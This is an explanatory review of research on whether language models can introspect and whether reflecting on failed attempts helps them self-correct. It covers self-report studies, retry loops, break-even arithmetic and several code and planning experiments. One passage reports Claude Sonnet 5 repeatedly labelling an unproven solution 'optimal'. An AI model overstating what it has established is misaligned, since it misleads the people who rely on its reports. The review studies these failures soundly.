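For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was no longer in the context. The models' self-reports stayed fairly consistent whether the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation or not, but their behaviour did not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been influencing the models' behaviour. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive link in separate conversations.

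For honesty, the link between what the models said and what they did mostly survived, so text in the context can't account for all of it. Training may have shaped both, although Kocielnik and colleagues consider this explanation provisional. Even if it is correct, it would not establish privileged access, because the researchers did not test whether another model could have predicted the behaviour equally well.

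Stating a method could similarly make a model more likely to use it. If a model writes that it will use all four numbers in a Countdown puzzle, it may then do so partly because it wrote that, even if it had no prior knowledge of how it solves such puzzles. An experimenter could check by having the model state its method in one conversation and solve the puzzle in another.

Babu and colleagues tested whether a self-description contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour it describes. Ten models described themselves, and other models read these descriptions before making 110 choices between pairs of options, such as a rounded or an exact figure for a headline. If a description captured what was distinctive about its author, the reader's choices should have become more like the author's.

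On a scale where 1 means identical choices, two runs of the same model scored about 0.98 against each other, and two unrelated models scored about 0.89. Reading another model's self-description, whether it was 100 or 2,000 words long, did not on average make a model's choices more like those of the model that wrote it. Models that read a list of the other model's actual answers to the same questions scored about 0.96 against it, so they could imitate another model when they had the right information. Even models that read their own descriptions moved away from their usual choices, and their score against those choices fell to about 0.92.

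The descriptions did work in one condition, where the researchers gave a model an explicit set of preferences to follow and then had it describe itself. Its description brought other models closer by 0.185, almost as much as the original instructions did (0.198). The model had those instructions in its prompt and could paraphrase them to describe its preferences accurately.

Babu and colleagues caution that an ineffective description isn't necessarily false. If a model writes that it values honesty and clarity, this may be true of every model in the study, in which case the reader learns nothing new. The experiment also concerned preferences, and a description of how to solve a type of problem might transfer better, since another model can follow useful instructions whether or not they accurately describe the model that wrote them.

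### What should count as introspection?

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose calling a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They apply this definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

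In the first example, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan think the description was most likely an imitation of how people talk about writing. Parts of it might loosely match what happened inside the model, but that wouldn't count as inside knowledge unless what happened caused the model to describe it that way.

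The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in the choice of each token. A model has no direct access to this setting, but a high temperature tends to make its text more erratic. Gemini, running at a low temperature, estimated that its temperature was low because its responses had been consistent. Given the same prompt at a high temperature, it did not report the setting accurately. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report.

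One objection is that anyone could make the same estimate by reading the text. Song and colleagues therefore require a model's access to its own states to be more reliable than an outsider's inference using the same amount of computation. According to Babu and colleagues, Song's group found that models reasoning about their temperature don't meet this standard.

Comșa and Shanahan don't require privileged access in their definition of introspection, because philosophers disagree about whether people have it. On some accounts, people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's, by interpreting behaviour. If that is right, requiring privileged access would exclude some of what we call introspection in people, which is a good reason to leave it out of the definition. But the stricter test is more useful for someone deciding whether to ask a model about itself, because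 if another reader of the same text would do as well, there is no special reason to trust the model's own account.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out another difficulty with the causal criterion. A state might cause an accurate report in ways we wouldn't want to count as introspection. The paper describes a stricter definition by Lindsey, which requires the link between state and report to be internal and to involve a representation of the state itself. The temperature example would fail this test because the link runs through text the model has already written.

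The essay also gives reasons to doubt that models would develop introspection on their own. They learn mainly by predicting text that others wrote, and information about their own activity helps little with that. Later training on problems with checkable answers might reward a model for noticing that an approach is failing, but the model could notice this by rereading the steps it has written. Even a model with some self-knowledge might not express it, because "I" in its training text almost always refers to someone else. An ability to report one kind of internal state also might not extend to others, which would fit Binder and colleagues' finding that their trained models did not improve consistently on other tests of self-knowledge.

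These arguments concern what we should expect, so experimental results can outweigh them. The essay accepts that deliberate training could produce introspection. The OpenAI models that passed Ackerman's checks are harder to reconcile with the essay's position, since he did not train them for the game. However, they seem to have used only information about which answer they were likely to give.

### Does introspection require experience?

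Most of these researchers study metacognition in terms of what it does. Comșa and Shanahan, for example, quote the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, who define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states so that the information can guide its behaviour. This is close to Nelson and Narens's combination of monitoring and control. A model could meet Kammerer and Frankish's definition without feeling anything. Comșa and Shanahan assume that Gemini estimated its temperature without conscious experience, and Li, Xiong and colleagues say that their use of words such as "metacognition" doesn't imply consciousness.

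The sceptical essay describes a hypothetical person who can reliably answer questions about their own mind but has no sense of looking inward. It leaves open whether this would count as introspection. Either way, the example suggests that accurate self-reports could occur without experience. Vivid self-reports could too, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any, much as Gemini described reading its poem aloud.

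Some people see a connection between introspection and consciousness, which are closely tied in humans. The essay allows that strong evidence of introspection in a model might reasonably make us think it more likely to be conscious. The experiments described here can't settle whether a model is conscious. In the Delegate Game, for instance, a model that passes on the right questions gets the same score whether or not it experiences doubt.

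## Does writing down what went wrong help a model on its next attempt?

A model can reflect on a failed attempt by rereading what it wrote, without access to its own internal workings. But it first has to detect the failure, and in many of the early experiments it relied on outside feedback to do so.

### The reflect-and-retry loop

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The model attempts the task.
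2. A checker, a set of tests or an answer key gives a verdict. If the attempt passed, the loop ends.
3. If the attempt failed, the harness asks the model to write down what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The harness puts this reflection into the prompt, often along with the failed attempt, and the model tries again.

The model retries until an attempt passes or it reaches the limit on attempts. The only information it carries over from a failed attempt is the text in its prompt.

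Noah Shinn and colleagues made this loop well known in 2023 with Reflexion, a system that keeps what *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes as a verbal memory of past failures. Also in 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, which works without an outside verdict on the answer. The model writes an answer, comments on it, and uses the comments to revise it.

### Eight kinds of reflection

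In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested which kinds of reflection help most. Nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and maths. For each wrong answer, the model reread the question and its working, saw the correct answer, and wrote a reflection. Software then blanked out the answer choices in the reflection, and the model tried the question again. GPT-4 got 786 questions right on its first attempt, which left 214 to retry.

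| What GPT-4 received before its second try | Final accuracy | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the news that it had been wrong | 82.7% | 19% |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2% | 21% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 25% |
| Instructions for solving the problem | 84.9% | 29% |
| An explanation of the error | 87.6% | 42% |
| A worked solution | 92.5% | 65% |
| All of these together | 93.2% | 68% |
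| All of these, with the answers left in | 97.1% | 86% |

GPT-4 could see the correct answer when it wrote the reflections, so the lower rows don't show that it had worked out why it failed. Even with the answer blanked out, a worked solution can lead straight to it, an indirect leak that Renze and Guven acknowledge. The rows show how much a good hint helps, but a model without an answer key would have to produce that hint unaided.

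The first row is more informative because it shows that GPT-4 fixed about a fifth of its errors when it was told only that they were errors. Renze and Guven suggest that it either worked more carefully or picked its second choice. The reflections added almost nothing for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.3% when it was told only that it had been wrong, and to 81.5% with all the reflections together.

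### Taking the verdict away

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the loop with and without an answer key. In both versions, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. The loop with the key stopped as soon as the answer was right, while in the other version the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from the third.

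| Question set | First answer | With answer key | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

The HotpotQA questions and prompts came from the Reflexion experiments, which had also used correct answers to decide when to stop. The gain disappeared without those answers. These samples are small, but GPT-3.5, which answered the full sets, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the correct answers and fell to 38.1% after one round without them. The rise meant that GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its errors, but two random guesses per question would have fixed half of them, since each question has five options and the guesses could skip those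 already rejected (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3).

The wording of the review prompt may explain part of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received a prompt to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 prompts that left open whether the answer was right. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one of these prompts, but only to 58.0% with another. None of the prompts they tried raised accuracy.

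Unaided review sometimes worked. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. She has invited 16 people, and bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first applied the reduction for absent guests twice and answered $18. On review, it missed this error and instead wrote that it had been wrong to say that she needs 0.75 bags per guest, a figure given in the problem. It then correctly calculated 16 × 0.75 × $2 = $24.

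Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine tests, in which the model had to write text containing 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that every word had to appear, but the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues ran the test with these prompts, self-correction raised the share of words covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they told the model at the start to include all the words, it covered 81.8% on its first try, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. The earlier gain came from a requirement that should have been clear in the first prompt. The Countdown prompt could have the same effect, because it only implies that every number must appear.

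### When revision raises accuracy

Revision can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, and the balance depends on how many of each the model starts with. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. The fix rate *c* is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate *h* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The right answers after revision are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that revision fixed:

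new accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*. This is positive only if

*c*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Reitich (2026) sets out this condition in *Correction and Corruption* and notes that Liu and Meng derived it independently in the same year. The right-hand side is the ratio of right to wrong first-try answers, which is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%.

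Suppose a model fixes 40% of its wrong answers and breaks 4% of its right ones, so that *c*/*h* is 10. If it starts with 800 right answers out of 1,000, it fixes 80 and breaks 32, and its accuracy rises from 80% to 84.8%. If it starts with 950, it fixes 20 and breaks 38, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 93.2%. The rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. If it starts at 95%, a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers its accuracy even if it fixes every error.

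This helps explain GPT-4's result on GSM8K, where 95.5% of its first answers were right. Reitich points out that only nine were wrong to begin with, and that revising without help reduced its right answers from 191 to 183. GPT-4 must therefore have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of the nine it corrected, which can't be determined from the totals.

Retrying only the answers known to be wrong, as in Bensal and colleagues' set-up, removes this risk because the model can't change a correct answer. Then *h* is zero and the new accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*, which can't be lower than *a*. GPT-4 went from 191 to 195 correct on the same 200 questions when the answer key determined which ones it retried, so it must have corrected exactly four wrong answers.

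The gains also add up over repeated rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if revision never breaks a right answer, accuracy after *t* rounds is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)^*t*, where *a* is the starting accuracy and *c* is the share of remaining errors fixed each round. This approaches 100% as the rounds continue. A model that starts at 80% and fixes a quarter of its remaining errors each round would reach 91.6% after three. Real models fall short because they can't solve some problems however often they try. Blind resampling would also raise accuracy over repeated rounds.

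### Noticing an error and repairing it

A model that isn't told whether its answer is right has to find its own errors before it can fix them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) therefore splits the fix rate and the break rate into two factors each, for a system that revises only the answers it flags as doubtful. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that the system flags, multiplied by the share of those that it repairs. The break rate is the share of right answers that it flags, multiplied by the share of those that it then makes wrong.

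For example, a system that flags 60% of its errors and repairs half of those has a fix rate of 30%. If it also flags 10% of its right answers and changes 40% of those to wrong ones, its break rate is 4%. The ratio of the two is 7.5, so revision raises accuracy if the system starts at 80% but lowers it if the system starts at 95%. In the study, leading models were already close to perfect on physical constants, and revision made them slightly worse. Flagging an error also helps little if the model never learned the right value, because another attempt won't produce it.

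Models that detect more of their errors don't always correct more of them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so it must have changed some answers it hadn't identified as wrong. The most accurate model in the study, a DeepSeek model at 94%, corrected only 16.7% of its errors. The few errors that an accurate model still makes are probably the hardest to fix, which would explain this result, though the paper presents it as a paradox.

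Knowing where an error is can help a model correct it, if the information is reliable. *AhaPro* (2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues, who found that models correct their reasoning better when they are told the location of the mistake. But in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, models corrected fewer errors when they were given their own guesses about the location. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. A wrong guess may direct the model's attention to a correct step.

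Repeated review tends to make a model's answers worse. The models tested in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) judged their answers correctly about 60 to 80% of the time. As the rounds went on, they flagged more of their wrong answers, but they also mistook many right answers for wrong ones and changed them, and overall they introduced more errors than they fixed.

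Even without a misjudgment, extra text in the prompt can lead a model to break a correct solution. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and the model broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the prompt also contained material written by another model. The experiment didn't include failing programs, so it can't show whether the material would have helped with those.

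### Unaided revision in newer models

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested models from 2023. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reached a similar conclusion about general tasks. It also found that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, and that a few kinds of task suit it unusually well even without that feedback.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for such tasks with more recent models. One was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model has to set variables to true or false to make a logical formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. The other tasks included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions. The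 models weren't told whether their answers were correct. The fix and break rates below are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

| Model and task | First-try accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | *c*/*h* | Ratio needed | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, satisfiability | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | Over 100 | 3.7 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 7.2 | 5.3 | 85.1% |
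| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 34.5% |

DeepSeek clearly improved on satisfiability problems, where it can test its solution against the formula and so rarely abandons a correct one. Claude Haiku did slightly worse on BBEH. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed over a quarter of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam to wrong ones, but still gained slightly because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

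Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily answers to each type of BBEH problem can be checked. Revision tended to raise accuracy more on types whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and on types that needed more reasoning (0.54). It raised accuracy little, or lowered it somewhat, on types that scored low on both, such as recommending a film.

These results are more favourable than those from 2023, and across all models combined, revision helped on every benchmark. But the study compared two or three model calls with one, and didn't test whether using the extra computation in another way, such as a majority vote over several answers, would have worked as well. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2% on GSM8K, while a method in which copies of a model debate each other scored 83.0% with the same number of responses.

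The gains were also small for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 97% to 100% on satisfiability, but by only 1 to 1.5 points on the two BBEH sets. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself while reasoning, so a separate review helps less.

A few results for o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, are similar. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) applied Self-Refine to the 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. In the second round of revision, o3-mini corrected one wrong answer from 2024 and changed no right answers to wrong ones. For 2025, it corrected two and changed two from right to wrong. It did worse at sorting words, where it corrected 8.75% of all items and changed 10% from right to wrong. These counts are too small to support firm conclusions, and none of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026.

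The method of revision can matter as much as the model. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared several methods on DeepSeek-V3. Self-Refine raised the model's score on four of six benchmarks, by as much as 20 points, and lowered it on the other two by less than a point. A version of Reflexion without outside feedback lowered the score on all six, by 2 to 25 points. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, possibly because models write more when a problem is hard.

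### Harder questions and doubtful answers

The break-even condition suggests saving reflection for questions the model probably got wrong. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tested something close to this, although the main experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the results may not apply to current models. The model answered a question four times independently, wrote a critique of each answer, and then gave a final answer after seeing all the answers and critiques. Yang did not tell the model whether its answers were right, and avoided repeated rounds because asking again can hint that the last answer was wrong.

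The critiques helped on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are truthful, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. In a sample of 1,000 questions checked by hand, the model's final answer was right 80.8% of the time when it saw only its earlier answers, and 76.2% when it also saw the critiques.

To find out why, Yang gave each question ten candidate answers and varied how many were right. Some of the wrong answers were the model's answers to a slightly altered version of the question, presented as answers to the original. Critiques improved the final answer when few candidates were right, but the benefit shrank as the share of right candidates grew. Critiques began to make the final answer worse when that share reached about 50% for questions that people had rated hard, 30% for medium ones and 20% for easy ones.

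We would expect the overall trend from the break-even condition, because when more candidates are right, more can be broken. The condition doesn't explain why the turning point was higher for hard questions. For that to happen, the fix and break rates would have to differ with difficulty.

Yang also found that the model mostly chose the most common answer among its candidates when it had no critiques, and did so less often when it had them. Departing from the most common answer can only help when that answer is wrong, and for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA it was usually right.

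A user who doesn't know the answer can't count the correct candidates, so Yang suggests checking how often the candidates agree. If a model gives the same answer nearly every time, reflection is unlikely to help. This rule will miss questions the model consistently gets wrong. An attempt to have GPT-4 estimate the share of correct candidates didn't work well. The harness that Cao and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly leaves an answer alone when the model's confidence scores indicate that it is reliable.

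### Turning lessons into instructions

In all of these experiments, a reflection is meant to help with the problem that prompted it. GEPA, a method Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead uses reflections to rewrite the instructions for a whole type of task. A language model reads records of several attempts, with their scores and any error messages, and proposes new instructions that address what went wrong. Software tests these on sample tasks, keeps the versions that do well, and repeats the process.

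On Countdown, the instruction "Use every number exactly once" applies to every puzzle, while the note "My equation leaves out 73" doesn't help with the next one. In the test where the task was to write text containing given words, adding a one-sentence instruction of this kind raised coverage from 53.0% to 81.8%, more than self-correction achieved.

GEPA needs verdicts only while it is developing the instructions. Afterwards, the model can use the instructions on problems whose answers nobody has checked. But the new instructions also apply to problems the model already solved with the old ones, so the break rate is no longer zero by design. A rule drawn from a few failures may be too narrow, or may distract the model from something it was doing well. A fair test would use problems that played no part in the rewriting, and count breaks as well as fixes.

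## How much of the gain comes from what the reflection says?

When a model fails, writes a reflection and then succeeds, the reflection may have helped, or the model may just have needed another try. The reflection's effect is the increase in successes over retrying without one.

### What extra tries achieve on their own

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* tries then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

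1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 0.3, the chance of at least one success rises from the earlier figure of 51% after two tries to 66% after three and 94% after eight. Tries with reflection have to exceed these rates, for the same number of tries, to show that the reflection helps.

The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that every task is equally hard. One of the code models described below solved 56.6% of its tasks on the first try. With that chance on every task, it would have solved over 99.9% of them in nine tries, but it solved only 74.9%. Many of the tasks it still failed were probably beyond it, so experiments need a real blind resampling group for comparison.

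Another useful control is a placebo, as in a drug trial. In a retry experiment, the placebo is a message that resembles feedback but carries no information about the fault. If real feedback works no better than the placebo, any improvement doesn't come from its content.

### Small code models do better without feedback

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used both controls. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, wrote short Python functions for the 378 tasks in the MBPP+ benchmark. After its first attempt, each model had up to eight retries on the tasks it had failed, under one of four conditions:

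- Blind resampling: the prompt contained the original task and nothing else.
- Placebo: the prompt also contained the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- Feedback: the prompt contained the failed program and the test output, with the failing input, the expected result and the actual result.
- Reflection: the prompt contained everything in the feedback condition, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

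The table shows the share of all tasks that each model had solved by the end.

| Model | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model scored 6.1 points higher when it just tried again than when it received feedback, even though feedback raised its score by 12.2 points over the first attempt. The placebo column shows that the loss relative to retrying came from seeing the failed program, which lowered the score by 6.1 points for the 1.5B model and 6.9 for the 3B model. The test output did not reliably recover any of this loss.

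With the 7B model, reflection scored 0.8 points higher than blind resampling. That is a difference of three tasks out of 378, which could easily be chance, and reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens. With the 1.5B model, reflection used 5.5 times as many tokens and solved fewer tasks. In every condition, about half of the gain from retrying came in the first two retries.

### Anchoring on the failed program

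Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the failed program is in the prompt, the model tends to copy it with small changes, whereas a fresh attempt can take a different approach. To measure this, Verma compared each program's text with that of the previous one. When the prompt contained the previous attempt, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14% under blind resampling.

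Reflection weakened the anchoring and cut the share of near-identical retries by roughly a third compared with feedback. Writing down why an approach failed may make the model more likely to try a different one. But the new approach can also be wrong, and accuracy did not closely track the drop in similarity. In the 1.5B model, reflection reduced the similarity between attempts about as much as in the 7B model, but the score stayed at 68.8%.

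A longer prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the extra text contains. Verma tested this by adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no detectable change in accuracy, which suggests that length alone does not cause the loss. However, those examples were correct programs for different tasks, so the comparison does not show that the harm depends on the code being the model's *own*. Verma did not test whether another model's failed attempt at the same task would do just as much damage.

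Anchoring should lower scores less when the first attempt is better, since the model has fewer mistakes to copy. Verma repeated the experiment on two DeepSeek-Coder models and on an uncompressed version of the 1.5B model. Across all six set-ups, models with higher first-attempt scores lost fewer points from seeing their failed programs (a correlation of 0.96).

Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because a model that fails fewer tasks retries fewer and so has fewer points to lose. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B failed 80% of its tasks and lost 13.8 points, while Qwen 3B failed 40% and lost 6.9, so both lost about 17% of the tasks they retried. Qwen 7B, the best model in the study, lost about 7%, so the penalty does seem to shrink for that model, though less smoothly than the correlation implies.

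All of these models are far smaller than the ones most people use now. The study also covered only short functions and one wording of the reflection prompt.

### What the test results add

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a similar experiment on even smaller models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) and reached a different conclusion about feedback. The study used only hard cases, 290 pairings of a model with a task on which eight earlier programs had all failed. For each pairing, the model then had four more tries under each condition.

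| What the retry prompt added | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and general coding advice | 11 |
| The failed program and up to six tests it failed | 26 |

The general advice was a placebo, with the same layout and number of bullet points as the test results but no facts about the failure. The model succeeded in 15 more cases with real test results than with the advice, so the content of the results apparently mattered. Even so, the model did no better than with blind resampling. The test results only offset the harm of seeing the failed program.

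İşcan also tested whether the harm came from the sentence telling the model that its solution had failed. Adding that sentence without the program made no clear difference. This suggests that the program itself caused the harm, although prompts with programs were also much longer, and İşcan did not separate the two effects.

Verma and İşcan disagree over test results, possibly because İşcan focused on hard cases or because the feedback listed up to six failed tests. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because in a separate sample of 60 cases the placebo did better than the real test results. The two studies agree more firmly that showing a small model only its failed program is worse than letting it start again.

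### Current models on a harder task

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DecompGym*, compared the same two approaches with current models, and reflection did better. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote programs to solve 81 planning problems, such as cutting ordered widths from as few pieces of stock material as possible. Each program had to use a prescribed method that splits a large problem into a main problem and smaller ones. A program passed if it ran within 60 seconds, found a valid solution within 1% of the best possible, and followed the method according to a separate GPT-6 Astra query that checked the code.

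Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. The researchers continued from each failure in two ways. In regeneration, their name for blind resampling, the model started again from the original task. In reflection, the model read its failed code, the program's output and the judge's reasons, wrote advice for the next attempt, and then tried again with both the old code and the advice.

| Attempts allowed, including the first | Failures fixed by regeneration | Failures fixed by reflection |
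|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 of 119 | 94 of 119 |
| 3 | 83 of 119 | 110 of 119 |
| 10 | 110 of 119 | 117 of 119 |

Much of the early lead comes from Claude Sonnet 5's trouble with one rule in the original prompt, which said that a solution not proven optimal must be labelled "feasible". In a cutting problem, the model found a solution that used 87 pieces of stock, the fewest possible, and labelled it "optimal". But its program had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated so far, so it hadn't proved that no better solution existed. The judge rejected the program and identified the line that set the label. After reflecting, the model wrote a program that again used 87 pieces, but this one first calculated a lower bound and claimed optimality only if the solution matched it.

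Without reflection, Claude Sonnet 5 made the same mistake on this problem ten times in a row. Blind resampling helps when a model's attempts vary, but it is little help with a mistake the model makes every time.

Cheng and colleagues counted the results again, accepting these unproven claims when the solutions themselves were good enough. The lead after one retry fell from 27 cases to 8. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 17 of the original 27. GPT-6 Luna gained nothing from reflection in the first three attempts, solving 75 of its 81 problems with it and 76 without it. After ten attempts, it had solved 80 with reflection and 77 without.

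Each model attempted each problem only once under each approach, so gaps of one or two problems mean little. The researchers read the judge's reasons for every rejection but did not check the programs it accepted.

### Why reflection won here

Cheng and colleagues tested much stronger models than Verma or İşcan, but strength alone does not explain the result. If anchoring does less harm as first attempts improve, we would expect reflection to stop lowering scores, but not to raise them. The gains in the DecompGym results were also not consistently related to strength. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest first-attempt score (57%) and gained 17 problems from a single reflection. GPT-6 Luna (78%) lost one, while Claude Opus 5 (86%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (90%) gained four each. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem on the first attempt, so they had no failures to reflect on.

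The quality of the feedback is a more likely explanation. After the judge rejected a program's method and explained why, the next attempt with reflection passed every check in 41 of 44 cases. When the solution was valid but not good enough, the only feedback was that it missed the target, and reflection fixed 25 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Luna's failures were mostly of this kind, which may be why it gained so little. In Verma's experiment, the test output showed that a function returned the wrong value, but the model still had to work out which part of the code caused the error.

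These two kinds of failure also differ in how hard they are to repair. Correcting a status label may take a few lines, while finding a better solution may require a new algorithm. Most of the method rejections came from Claude Sonnet 5, so the comparison partly reflects that model's tendencies. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was stronger at this task than the model it was correcting. When a reflection repeats the judge's explanation, its accuracy is weak evidence of the model's ability to diagnose itself.

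The type of task may matter too. A model can rewrite a short Python function from scratch without losing much, but Claude Sonnet 5's cutting program was 184 lines long, and nearly all of it was sound. The model advised itself to change only the label. Copying the old program hurt the small models, but it could help in a case like this.

Cheng and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the old code, the judge's reasons and the written advice. It therefore supports using all three together over blind resampling, but doesn't show that reflecting contributed anything. A simple check would be to give the model the old code and the judge's reasons for its next attempt, but skip the reflection. Of the explanations considered here, informative feedback has the most support, because its effect shows up within a single study. But no one has yet run the same models on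 both kinds of task with both kinds of feedback.

### Does the advice have to match the failure?

If a diagnosis helps because it identifies the fault, advice about a different fault should help less. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested this by having Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs that made a simulated robot arm lift and stack cubes. When a program failed, software sorted the failure into one of 14 types and added a prewritten instruction to the next prompt, such as to grasp an object at its centre. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. The researchers repeated this with different kinds of advice, starting from the same 252 failures each time.

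| What the model received | Failures fixed within five retries |
|---|---|
| The original task only | 68.3% |
| Advice for the failure that had occurred | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |
| The failed program and matching advice, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

The advice clearly helped, but it didn't have to match the failure to do so. Instructions about grasping and lifting are useful to any program that picks up a cube, so the model could benefit from them whatever had gone wrong. The results don't rule out a small benefit from matching, up to about five points. A more precise diagnosis than one of 14 labels might also have helped more.

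General advice can help even before the model has failed. When Aphale and Singh put the fixed advice into the first prompt on 700 new scenes, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. Within six attempts, the model solved 92.4% of the scenes this way, compared with 89.6% when it received advice only after a failure and the advice was matched to that failure. The first prompt also had a more detailed instruction about writing the program, so the advice may not account for all of the gain.

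General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. The robot needed to hold a nut by the rim to fit it over a peg, but the advice said to grasp objects at the centre. The model fixed 82.5% of its failures with the advice and 97.5% without it.

All of this advice was prewritten, but in an earlier run Aphale and Singh had the model write its own critique, in at most six sentences, after reading its failed program and the execution log. With these critiques in the prompt, the model fixed 56.0% of its failures, versus 70.6% with blind resampling. The model didn't see the old program when it tried again, so copying from it can't explain the lower rate. The critiques may have been wrong, or they may have kept the model focused on the approach that had failed. Aphale and Singh tested one small model with one critique prompt, and larger models may diagnose their failures better.

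### Making the same mistake again

Another way to test a diagnosis is to see whether the next attempt avoids the fault. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy or closely resemble an existing test item.

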